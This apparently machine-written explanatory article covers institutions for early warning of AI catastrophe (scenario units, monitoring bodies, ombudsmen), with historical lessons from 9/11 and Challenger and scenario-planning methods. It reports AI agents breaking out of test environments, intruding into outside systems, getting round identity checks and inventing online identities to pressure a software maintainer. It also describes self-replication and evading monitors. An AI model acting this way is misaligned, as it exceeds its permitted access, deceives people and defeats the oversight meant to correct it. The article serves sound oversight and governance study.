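# Institutions for early warning of AI catastrophe: scenario units, monitoring bodies and ombudsmen

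## Scenario units, monitoring bodies and ombudsmen defined

Early warning institutions for AI are permanent organisations that try to detect a coming disaster while people can still prevent it. A scenario unit imagines how the disaster could unfold, a monitoring body looks for evidence that it has begun, and an ombudsman takes reports from people who have noticed something wrong. Governments have long kept similar offices for other dangers, such as wars, floods and bank failures, but proposals to build them for AI are recent.

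### Catastrophic risk and where it comes from

A catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes or enables harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of vital services or a lasting loss of human control. One route is misuse, such as somebody with little training following a model's instructions to produce a dangerous pathogen. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could help novices do this.

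Harm can also come by accident. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions, might manage part of a power grid, misread a fault and cut off the wrong lines. The failure might then spread to hospitals and water pumps. Loss of control is a separate category, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. An example would be a model that copies itself to computers outside the company that built it and keeps running where nobody can switch it off.

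Researchers do not agree on a full list of catastrophic AI risks. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorted them into malicious use, an AI race, organisational accidents and rogue AIs. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses six, including environmental harm, geopolitical harm, and sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. This disagreement is a practical problem for a warning body, because its staff have to know what to warn about. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, compared the definitions of loss of control in laws, reports and expert statements and found that they differ even on whether people could regain control afterwards. They argue that vague definitions invite "crying wolf" over events that fall short of loss of control. They propose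 three degrees: deviation, which does some harm but is fairly easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

Much of the relevant evidence is inside frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some governments have set up AI security institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks. Britain uses this name, while many other countries call theirs an AI safety institute.

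Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". The grade describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. It is also based on systems from mid-2025 or earlier, and there have been incidents since. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous agent had got into its systems. Five days later Hugging Face and OpenAI attributed the intrusion to two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, which had broken out of an isolated test environment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) cites a reconstruction of roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The legal research institute LawAI (2026) recorded that Anthropic, Meta and the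 UK's AI Security Institute announced containment failures of their own within weeks.

These were deviations on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose. The agents seem to have been trying to finish a task rather than pursue any larger aim. The events were also near misses, meaning they could have caused serious harm but did not. Warning bodies exist largely to learn from such events.

### Three bodies, three questions

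A scenario unit is a permanent team that works out how a catastrophe could happen and what would be needed to prevent or contain it. It writes each scenario as a chain of events, with a list of indicators attached. An indicator is an observable fact, chosen in advance, that would be more likely if the scenario were under way.

A monitoring body is a permanent organisation that collects evidence on whether a dangerous development has begun. Its staff agree beforehand on thresholds, the levels of evidence at which they will raise an alarm or take some other step. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, distinguishes between indicators and indications. An indicator is a behaviour that would be worrying if anyone saw it, such as an AI system acquiring resources without permission, and an indication is documented evidence that the behaviour is occurring. In these terms,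 a scenario unit produces indicators and hands them to a monitoring body, which looks for indications.

An ombudsman is an independent office that receives concerns from individuals, looks into them and makes recommendations, usually without power to give orders. *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, a discussion paper from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), asks of every catastrophic risk what its warning signs are and who should watch for them. A scenario unit can address the first question and a monitoring body the second. An ombudsman adds a place to report something that nobody had thought to watch for.

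### One case through all three

Several lines of research make it reasonable to plan for a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes future systems that could obtain computing power, copy their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. If such a system were also capable of catastrophic harm, stopping it could be extraordinarily difficult, partly because frontier models are small enough to run on a cluster of machines that no authority monitors. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes the ability to replicate from the inclination to do so, and demonstrates the ability in tests. Uuk and colleagues still class autonomous replication as "speculative", but they had only two studies to draw on, with conflicting findings.

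The scenario team starts from a bad outcome, in which a copy of the model is running on machines the lab does not control, and works backwards. Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for loss of control, and the team has to account for each. The model must be able to undermine control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must have put it somewhere with enough access to do harm. To reach the bad outcome, the model would need a route out of the test environment, somewhere to run, a means of payment and enough time before anyone looked. For each of these, the team writes down what trace the step would leave and what would block it. Traces might include an unusually large transfer from the machines that hold the weights, or a computing bill that belongs to no project. The team might also recommend that hosting companies and labs agree in advance whom to call at night.

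Real incidents help a scenario team correct such a list. Bengio and colleagues reported that models in late 2025 could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing, and a team might have counted those checks as a solid barrier. In one of the 2026 incidents, an Anthropic model needed an account on a public software site, tried and failed to get money for a phone number, and then completed the registration another way. The site's check is weaker than a cloud company's, but the team would still want to reassess the barrier.

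The monitoring body takes over the list. Its staff arrange to receive certain network records from the lab and reports from hosting companies. They decide to call the lab after one trace and raise an alarm after two within a week. Suppose they find a single unexplained bill, which may well come from a forgotten experiment. They call the lab, get a vague answer and log it.

Meanwhile, a technician at a hosting company writes to the ombudsman about a new customer who has rented many machines, replies to messages within seconds at any hour and refuses to talk by phone. The technician has no proof and has never heard of the scenario. The ombudsman's staff register the report, question the company and send a summary to the monitoring body, which already has the unexplained bill. Together, the bill and the report cross the threshold. The detail about instant replies then goes back to the scenario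 team, who had not thought of it and add it to the list.

At this point the bodies have raised an alarm and made a recommendation, but the lab or the government still has to stop the model.

The example is invented, but similar events were reported in the summer of 2026. After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which a model had reached the real systems of outside organisations. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic could have answered "is it happening?" from its records about three months sooner. In the most serious case at the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to put pressure on the maintainer, who saw through the deception and refused the code. An ombudsman's job is to collect observations like the maintainer's.

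### What they are not

A regulator makes binding rules and punishes those who break them. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants an American regulator that would license frontier labs and prohibit capabilities such as unauthorised replication. The regulator's proposed mandate also includes assessing threats, scenarios and trends, so a scenario unit could be part of a regulator. Its work would still differ from licensing, because licensing staff need rules that companies can comply with, while scenario staff need only a plausible way for things to go wrong.

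A monitoring body's work has no end date, whereas an audit ends once the auditors have checked whether an organisation has done what a standard, a law or its own promises require. The outside review that followed the Hugging Face intrusion was also limited. OpenAI engaged two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess its models' behaviour, and METR made clear that its own review would be brief and would address specific questions, without a full search for root causes.

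A monitoring body is most likely to be confused with a model-testing institute, such as an AI security institute, and governments may assume that the institute already does the monitoring. Testers measure what a given model can do under conditions they have set. Monitors would use those results, but they would also need facts that tests don't provide, such as who is renting computers and what happened at another lab last week. Testing institutes' mandates are often deliberately narrow. LawAI reports that current proposals for Germany's planned institute favour a strictly technical and scientific remit over a new regulatory authority.

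A forecasting group estimates probabilities and dates. A scenario unit describes how an event could happen and how to prepare for it, which can be useful even when nobody can sensibly estimate the event's probability or date. The two work well together. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* recommends pairing scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections, and Bengio and colleagues took their scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and their forecasts from another organisation.

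Emergency response teams start work once something has gone wrong. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for response protocols for cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI. Such a team depends on the warning bodies for early notice and on the scenario unit for guidance on what to rehearse.

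Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes an institution that is close to a scenario unit. About fourteen resident scholars, with a budget of roughly $12 million a year, would write structured scenario analyses for regulators and examine incidents afterwards. They would need no access to labs' models or data, because they would study actors, incentives and institutions. This would keep the institution cheap and independent, but it also means the scholars could explain why a lab might skimp on containment but not how a particular model might escape.

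### Seven institutions against the Cylons

The blog Artificial Futures sets out a fuller design in three posts. The first argues for adversarial design, kill switches and some planned unpredictability. Adversarial design here means assuming that the opponent has a plan, a concrete list of actions that defenders can try to counter. The second post proposes seven institutions. Five provide analysis and advice to the legitimate governing bodies, and two can veto decisions. The last post, *Galactic Institutions*, tries the framework out on the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, since there has been no real AI takeover to test it on. It names three of the seven institutions: the Scenario Laboratory, the Risk Monitoring Institution and the Ombudsman.

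In the series, humans live on twelve colonies and once fought a war against the Cylons, intelligent machines they had built. After forty years of silence, the Cylons return. They have built agents who pass as human and planted malware in the software that runs the human fleet. Gaius Baltar, a scientist who holds codes to the defence network, shares them with a woman who turns out to be a Cylon. The defences and ships fail, and nuclear weapons kill all but about fifty thousand of the billions of people in the colonies.

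The blog's imagined Scenario Laboratory identifies six possible threats: a nuclear strike from orbit, infiltration of key personnel, corruptible software across the fleet, a biological weapon, a revolt seeded from within, and more advanced Cylons. It derives them from weaknesses that are already visible. The Cylons know where the humans live but not vice versa, so the colonies cannot deter a first strike by threatening to retaliate. The laboratory's main recommendation is to find the Cylons.

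The Risk Monitoring Institution then looks for evidence and finds no build-up of biological weapons. It might notice that people with hardly any past keep appearing around senior officers, though the author concedes that it might not. Most complaints to the Ombudsman are noise, but an unusual share comes from people near the military leadership. An unnamed body for evaluating new enemy capability has nothing to do for forty years because nobody captures a new Cylon model. A power to annul financial dealings retroactively also goes unused. The author deliberately left both idle because some institutions will matter more than others, and the designers may not know in advance which.

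Captain William Adama refuses to update his ship's software. To the monitors this looks like a symptom of division in the ranks, yet the refusal saves his ship and what remains of humanity. The author treats it as a false alarm that might do some good by prompting the colonies to prepare. It could as easily do great harm, because a government that took the refusal for disloyalty might order Adama to install the update, and the last working warship would then fail with the others. Monitors considering the software scenario should have sent someone to ask what worried him. They can learn little from an indicator until they know which scenario they are comparing it with.

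The author chose the attack and decided what each body would see, so the exercise cannot show how often such bodies would catch a real attack. Four of the six scenarios come true in the series, but that is largely because the author had already watched it. The author also assumes that the colonies would act on the warnings, although five of the seven institutions can only advise. A story can test whether the jobs fit together, and whether people doing them would ask questions that nobody else had a reason to ask. In the post's best example, the institutions' staff would ask why there is a code for switching off the whole defence network and why a scientist holds it. Anyone listing ways to lose the network would reach that question without knowing the plot.

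*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a survey of methods from novels and films to role-play, argues that workshops, scenarios and role-plays need to be realistic, integrative and data-driven. The Cylon test is not very realistic, integrative or data-driven, and its author presents it as fun. It would be easy to arrange a harder version in which one person writes the attack and another, who has not seen it, writes the scenarios and indicators first.

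## The argument for permanent warning bodies

People who want permanent warning bodies usually start from a disaster that somebody saw coming. In August 2026 a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency did so for AI, in Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), comparing that summer's AI incidents with the signs that came before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Fukushima meltdown. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

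1. Catastrophes usually follow signs that someone could have read.
2. Ordinary organisations fail to put the signs together, because each holds only a part and acting early is costly.
3. A permanent body with that one task would do better.
4. People with power would act on its warnings in time.

The conclusion depends on all four. A government could be right to believe the first two and still waste its money if the new office reads signs no better than the old offices did or if nobody listens to it.

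### Flight schools and suicide hijackings

The 9/11 attacks are the usual evidence for the first two premises. *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's official report, blames failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Several officials had considered that an aircraft could be used as a weapon, so the chapter does not use "failure of imagination" to mean that nobody had thought of it. In 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a Learjet with explosives in Atlanta and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but had no mechanism for getting rules of engagement from the president, and the exercise ended without a clear answer. In 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among their scenarios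 but judged it unlikely because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but dropped the idea partly because it seemed too unrealistic.

Nobody developed these scenarios further. American intelligence officers had spent decades after Pearl Harbor developing methods for avoiding surprise attacks, and the commissioners found four steps common to almost all of them. Analysts work out how an enemy could attack, choose indicators of such an attack, collect intelligence on those indicators, and arrange defences against the most dangerous possibilities. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center, which was responsible for warning of terrorist attacks, took none of these steps for attacks using aircraft. The commissioners believed that such an analysis would soon have shown that the plotters needed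 someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. Flight training would then have been an obvious indicator. In July 2001 the FBI had a report of possible terrorists taking flight training in Arizona. In August officers arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The CIA's director received a briefing that month headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on warning.

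The information was also scattered. The CIA's director knew about the Moussaoui case weeks before the FBI's assistant director for counterterrorism did. Staff at the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, could have worked out a future hijacker's full name from their own database, but they saw their job as answering requests, and nobody made one. Al Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans before the September 11 attacks, so measures such as sending troops to Afghanistan looked out of proportion. The commissioners concluded that it is hardest to mount a major effort "while a problem still seems minor".

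### The night before the Challenger launch

In the Challenger case, a small group of engineers at one company, Morton Thiokol, had most of the relevant facts and had put them together fairly well. Thiokol made the shuttle's booster rockets in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far, and hot gas got past the first seal in two of the joints. Thiokol then tested how well a squeezed O-ring followed the metal as a joint opened. At 100°F the ring kept contact, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the testers stopped. That July the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order".

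On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA and its contractor Thiokol held a teleconference about launching the space shuttle Challenger the next morning, when forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C). According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected to a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch because it might ground the shuttle until April. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and one of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Half an hour later the company recommended launching. Lund testified that contractors normally had to show that the motor was ready, but his side had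 slipped into trying to prove that it would fail, which they couldn't do. The shuttle broke apart soon after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

Stronger evidence was available in NASA's own flight records. The managers had compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage, and since damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F they saw no pattern. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident put the undamaged flights back into the comparison. O-rings had suffered heat damage on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the four coldest flights would all have been among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. (The commissioners drew the line between warm and cold afterwards, which makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is.)

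Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, an article on the work of the sociologist Diane Vaughan, explains that the engineers did not have enough data to persuade the managers. The data they had access to would have made a much better case, but nobody had tabulated it. Vaughan's own explanation is the "normalization of deviance", in which people who keep getting away with a departure from the rules come to treat it as normal.

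### What hindsight adds

Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the Pearl Harbor attack, would distrust both of these stories. The 9/11 Commission quoted her observation that it is "much easier after the event to sort the relevant from the irrelevant signals". Beforehand, there are a great many signals, and each has several possible meanings. Clarke testified that a warning of suicide hijacking would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of threat reports.

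The commissioners knew how the attack had happened when they offered flight training as an example of an indicator. A team working in 1999 would also have had to consider truck bombs, boats and poison gas, each with its own indicators, and it might have ranked aircraft low.

The best answer to Wohlstetter is that a team can choose its indicators in advance. Clarke and the aviation analysts described their scenarios before the attack, and it takes little reasoning to see that a suicide hijacking needs a pilot. Monitors with a list of such needs can search 100,000 reports for a few particular facts instead of asking what each report might mean. They will still find many innocent student pilots, but there will be much less noise.

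Wohlstetter's objection is weaker against the Challenger evidence. Boisjoly wrote his memo six months before the accident, and anyone with the flight records could have made the temperature table on the evening before the launch. Nobody did, because it was nobody's job to look for a pattern across all the flights. The first premise therefore seems true in a limited form. There are often signs beforehand, but usually only people already looking for such signs can understand them.

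### Telling a sound warner from a mistaken one

After leaving government, Clarke wrote *Warnings* (2017) with R. P. Eddy to help decision-makers recognise the lone expert who is right. They call such people Cassandras, after the princess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. The book presents seven case studies of accurate warnings that were ignored, according to Shelf Awareness' review, *Warnings* (2017). Clarke describes several in The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, including that of Ivor van Heerden, who modelled storm surges at Louisiana State University. Before Hurricane Katrina, van Heerden concluded that the levees around New Orleans could not withstand a hurricane that powerful.

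The authors used these cases to build a checklist, the "Cassandra Coefficient", which covers the warner, the predicted event, the decision-makers and the critics. In a talk reported in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke explained that a sound warner is a recognised expert in the field who works from data and has asked other experts to disprove the warning, which none of them could do. The rest of the checklist is largely about bad reasons for ignoring a warning. For instance, decision-makers may dismiss an event because it has never happened before, or because several people share responsibility and none feels obliged to act.

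These tests would screen out most cranks, but a warning office would have a harder time with experts who disagree. In Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), a professional investor applied the checklist to Bernard Madoff, whose investment fund was a huge fraud. The warner scored high and the decision-makers moderate, but the warning and its critics scored low. The reviewer concluded that the book's advice would have given the Madoff warnings somewhat low priority, although Madoff was one of the cases Clarke and Eddy had used to build the checklist. The reviewer tried the checklist on several other warnings and kept getting inconclusive results.

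### Warnings that nobody remembers

A deeper problem is that Clarke and Eddy drew their cases from disasters that had already happened. Suppose 1,000 competent experts each warn of a different disaster and ten of the disasters happen. An investigator who starts from those ten will find that experts foresaw them all, and may conclude that expert warnings are very reliable, but 990 of the warnings an official receives will come to nothing. Bayesian Investor makes this point about an analyst who correctly predicted Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008, noting that thousands of similarly competent people are always warning that something is wrong with some company. NASA's managers made much the same error when they looked only at the damaged flights.

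Successful warnings vanish from the record too. Grabo writes in *Warning Intelligence* that "a non-event attracts no attention". If a country learns of a planned attack and calls up its army, the enemy may cancel, and the people who gave the warning then look foolish. The Y2K computer bug is hard to classify for this reason. Programmers had spent years repairing software beforehand, which may be why New Year 2000 passed quietly, but the review lists Y2K among the failed warnings.

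Case studies leave out false alarms, which makes warners look better than they are, and averted disasters, which has the opposite effect. Nobody knows which omission is larger. A permanent office could at least find out how often its own warners are right by logging every warning on arrival and checking years later what became of it. This is a better argument for such an office than the seven case studies are. Until such a log exists, an expert's warning deserves a simple check, such as a phone call or a request for data, but usually no more.

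Dismissing every warning also fails. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, repeats a story about a researcher who served in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Worried colleagues came to him every year to predict war, and he denied it each time. He said, "I was only wrong twice," which made him right more than 95% of the time, but he had missed both world wars.

### Would a new office do better?

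Clarke and Eddy propose a National Warning Office, attached to the American president, to look across the government for possible disasters that no part of it is addressing. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, make a similar case for New Zealand. They argue that ordinary departments will never be enough, because daily business crowds out slow problems, every department thinks its own risks are important, and nobody can learn by experience from a catastrophe that has not happened. Before Covid-19, New Zealand's pandemic plans focused on influenza, and decision-makers had not considered closing the border, one of the measures that later worked best. A central body with time to study worst cases might have considered it.

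Betts is the main critic of this idea. He argues that reorganising agencies cannot prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, leaders have little time, and reforms weaken over time. He also argues that most proposed remedies create problems of their own. For example, leaders can easily discount a devil's advocate when they know that disagreeing is that person's job.

The Yom Kippur War supports Betts's argument. After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, reformers proposed a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the Foreign Ministry and a central evaluation unit. Betts notes that the United States already had an equivalent of each, yet American intelligence also failed to predict the war.

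The United States also had something like a warning office before 9/11. A 1992 study for the CIA's director recommended strengthening the post of national intelligence officer for warning, but the 9/11 Commission heard that the measures languished under later directors. Responsibility for warning of terrorism then passed to the Counterterrorist Center, whose 30 to 40 analysts spent most of their time on collecting intelligence. The centre set up a branch for strategic assessment in July 2001, and its head started work on 10 September. The commissioners wrote that the old warning methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". If they were right, the words "one task" in the third premise are important, because staff with a second, more urgent task will do that one first.

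Even a system with a single task can break down. In July 1985, NASA's system for tracking unsolved problems included a formal bar on launching until the O-ring problem was dealt with. Mulloy waived the bar for six flights in a row. In December, a Thiokol engineer proposed closing the problem while his colleagues were still trying to solve it. Asked why, he told the Challenger commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff then mistakenly marked the problem as closed five days before Challenger's launch.

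Betts's argument may apply less to AI, because he was writing about a country that already had the CIA, the National Security Agency, several military intelligence services and other agencies, so another office could add only a little. Far fewer people have the job of looking across frontier labs, and the government institutes that test models often have narrow remits, so a new office would probably add more. It might still decline after a few quiet years, as Betts would expect.

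### Would people with power listen?

The Challenger accident also appears to support the fourth premise. Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the two most senior officials in the launch decision, did not know that Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch. At about 11:30 the night before the launch, Mulloy told Aldrich about rough weather in the booster recovery area but did not mention the O-rings. The Challenger commission judged it "highly unlikely" that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known everything.

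That judgement may be too generous. Several NASA managers testified that they would have objected if they had known more, but it would have been hard to say anything else after seven deaths. NASA headquarters had also received a warning in August 1985, when Thiokol and NASA's own booster managers briefed it on the damaged seals. The commissioners thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight, but the flights continued. The presenters had called the seal critical but had also advised that it was safe to keep flying, and busy people who hear both will tend to remember the second.

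Senior leaders had also heard about al Qaeda. Presidents Clinton and Bush both told the 9/11 Commission that they had understood Osama bin Laden was a danger. A week before the attacks, Clarke asked the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, to imagine the day after a strike that had killed hundreds of Americans. Clarke has since conceded that even accepting all his advice immediately would not have prevented 9/11.

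These cases fit Betts's central claim that the main fault lies with leaders who hear correct estimates and dismiss them. Earlier false alarms make such dismissals more likely. In May 1973 David Elazar, Israel's chief of staff, expected an attack that did not come. By October, when he was right, he had lost too much credibility to sway his colleagues.

The fourth premise currently has the least support, and proposals for bodies that only analyse and advise depend on it. Betts's diagnosis implies that better reports will achieve little if leaders remain free to ignore them, though warning bodies can still be useful. A government can restrict that freedom, for instance with an act-or-explain duty, which requires whoever receives a recommendation to follow it or give reasons for not doing so. The AI risks council proposed in the Oman Observer would send its weekly assessment to one senior official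 who is accountable for what happens next.

### A catastrophe with no readable signs

All of these cases had warning signs, but an AI catastrophe might come without any, either because a model's abilities grew abruptly or because something hid those abilities.

There is some evidence for the first possibility. In a 2024 law review article, Kolt described a model that went from failing logic and mathematics questions to answering them almost perfectly, simply because its developers trained it for longer. Kolt also noted that researchers see only the abilities they test for, so a model may be able to do more than anyone realises. A monitoring body could therefore do its work properly, report nothing unusual, and learn a month later that the model had been dangerous for weeks.

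However, a sudden gain in ability need not lead to a sudden catastrophe, because ability is only one of the three conditions for loss of control. Another is access, which depends on people's decisions, and monitors can watch those decisions even when they cannot predict the ability. Monitors can also set their thresholds well below the dangerous level, although a big enough jump would pass both at once.

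Concealment is a harder objection to answer. If a model behaves well because it can tell that it is being tested, or if a lab keeps quiet about a bad result, monitors learn little from seeing nothing wrong. Al Qaeda hid its plans too, but it could not avoid training pilots. The equivalent for an escaped AI model is probably computing power, which somebody has to supply and bill for. Records held by outsiders are useful here because neither the model nor the lab controls them. OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents were behind the Hugging Face intrusion, although there were traces in Hugging Face's systems. A more capable model trying to stay hidden might take far fewer actions and make them look like ordinary customer traffic.

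No monitoring body could warn of a model that passed every test and then did irreversible harm in the first hour after release. Protection against that has to be in place before there is any sign of danger, for example through strict limits on what a new model can access. Recommending such limits is a job for a scenario unit.

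## How a scenario unit works

A scenario unit has to advise on dangers that have left no evidence yet, and its staff can write up only a few dozen of the many scenarios they could imagine. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) set out a method for choosing these scenarios and turning them into a list of things a government should be able to do. They adapted it from defence and flood planning, where planners also face futures they cannot predict.

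### Why not start with the likeliest danger?

Many governments keep a risk register, a list that scores dangers by likelihood and impact. They multiply the two to get an expected harm and prepare first for the dangers that score highest. This works tolerably well for river floods, which have happened many times, but for AI the likelihood is mostly guesswork. Suppose an escaped model would kill a million people. If the yearly chance of that is 1 in 1,000, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, which puts the scenario near the top of the list. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected toll is ten deaths a year, fewer than for many ordinary hazards. Experts' timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude, so respected experts could support either figure.

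The UK's National Security Risk Assessment, which underlies its public risk register, leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 years. (Mengesha and colleagues take both limits from publications of 2018 and 2021, so the current rules may differ.) The time horizon is probably the bigger problem for AI. Some forecasts already put extreme AI risks well above the likelihood threshold, but a government might need more than two years to pass a law that lets it shut down a data centre. In that case, the risk would enter the assessment too late for the government to legislate. The register also treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a slow pressure on society, rather than a potential sudden emergency.

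A high ranking can mislead planners too, if they prepare for only one version of the event. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's register from 2008 to 2020, yet planners did not anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms.

Risk registers let a minister compare AI with floods and power cuts when money is limited. Mengesha and colleagues' method roughly ranks priorities within AI but can't compare AI with other risks, so somebody else has to decide how much money AI should get.

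### Choosing which scenarios to write

Mengesha and colleagues choose scenarios for variety instead of likelihood. They start with four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks or accidents involving AI, and cyber incidents involving AI. For each class they pick three yes-or-no questions, which they call axes.

| Class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
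|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few actors have the capability? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Power concentration | Did somebody intend the outcome? | Did the actor have authority to use AI this way? | Did the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Did somebody intend the outcome? | Did the actor have authority to use AI this way? | Do only a few actors have the capability? |
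| AI and cyber | Did somebody intend the outcome? | Do only a few actors have the capability? | Did the AI act without human approval? |

Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible sets of answers, and the team looks for one scenario to fit each set. If several fit, it takes the most severe. This grid of answers makes people write scenarios that would not otherwise occur to them. Someone listing biological threats from memory would probably think of terrorists, but the grid also has a place for an accident at a licensed laboratory whose staff were using AI as permitted. In an American set of 15 national planning scenarios written without such a grid, 12 were about terrorism.

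Four classes of eight would make 32 scenarios, but the published library has 28 or 29 (the paper is inconsistent), so a few combinations presumably went unfilled. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of axes is also a source of bias. None of the axes covers how fast a crisis unfolds or which country it starts in, so the library could lean heavily towards slow crises or American ones without anybody noticing.

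The UK has tried a different approach, in which each scenario describes a whole world. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how the office made its first set in 2023. Officials and more than 70 experts picked five uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become, and defined two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They discarded those that made no sense, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition has six uncertainties and five new scenarios. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and misaligned systems (ones that do not act as their makers intended) pose severe risks.

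The office gives no likelihoods and assumes that the UK government does nothing, so that departments can test their own policies against each world. A transport or schools official can use these scenarios, but an emergency planner would struggle to, because they describe the world in 2030, not a specific incident. The two kinds of scenario can be used together. Mengesha and colleagues checked their library against the five worlds and judged that every scenario could happen in at least two of them, though the library fits Take-Off better than Slow Burn.

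### Writing backwards from the failure

A useful scenario is very specific. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one that the US Treasury wrote for insurers. A car bomb goes off at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, releasing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium in a light wind from the southwest. Insurers need that much detail to work out which of their customers' buildings would be contaminated. The writers of an AI scenario would similarly have to decide which model was involved, whose machines it ran on, what time the incident happened and who noticed first.

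One good way to find these details is to imagine the failure and work backwards. The head of the unit might tell the staff that it is next March and the lab's containment plan has failed, and ask each to write down privately how it happened. People who would hesitate to criticise a colleague's plan may find this easier. The staff then trace each answer back to the present, noting what could have blocked each step.

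A neat chain of events can start to look like the only route to the disaster, so a team should write at least two chains for each bad outcome and ask which preparations would help with all of them.

### Working out what a government would need

Mengesha and colleagues define a capability as an action plus its target, such as "cut off" plus "computing power". They list 65. Raters take each scenario and each capability in turn, and begin with three yes-or-no tests, or gates:

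- **Applicable (A):** the scenario creates a need for the capability.
- **Deployable (D):** a competent government could use it in time without special preparation.
- **Necessary (N):** the response fails without it, because there is no realistic substitute.

Raters also score capabilities from 1 to 3 on two scales. For effectiveness (E), 1 means the capability makes no noticeable difference and 3 means it changes the course of the crisis. For side effects (X, for "externalities"), 1 means it takes only money and effort, and 3 means it causes harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger. If a capability isn't applicable, raters leave its other ratings blank.

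Mengesha and colleagues published no completed rating, so this example is invented. It uses a scenario they mention, in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud machines. The capability being rated is cutting off computing power, which here means ordering the hosting company to shut the machines down. The model copies itself on Monday night. The lab finds out on Wednesday morning and calls the government. By Friday there are copies in three countries.

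The rater first decides when the government would act. This is the earliest point at which the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the measure could reach its target. On Monday night the need exists but nobody knows about it, so the rater chooses Wednesday.

The capability is applicable. The rater gives it a 2 for effectiveness, because a shutdown would stop the known copy but there might be another. The need for it is debatable, since most hosting companies would probably switch the machines off if asked. The rater decides that the government can't rely on that, marks the capability as necessary and records the assumption. Side effects also get a 2, because other customers share the machines and a clinic's booking system might be down for a day.

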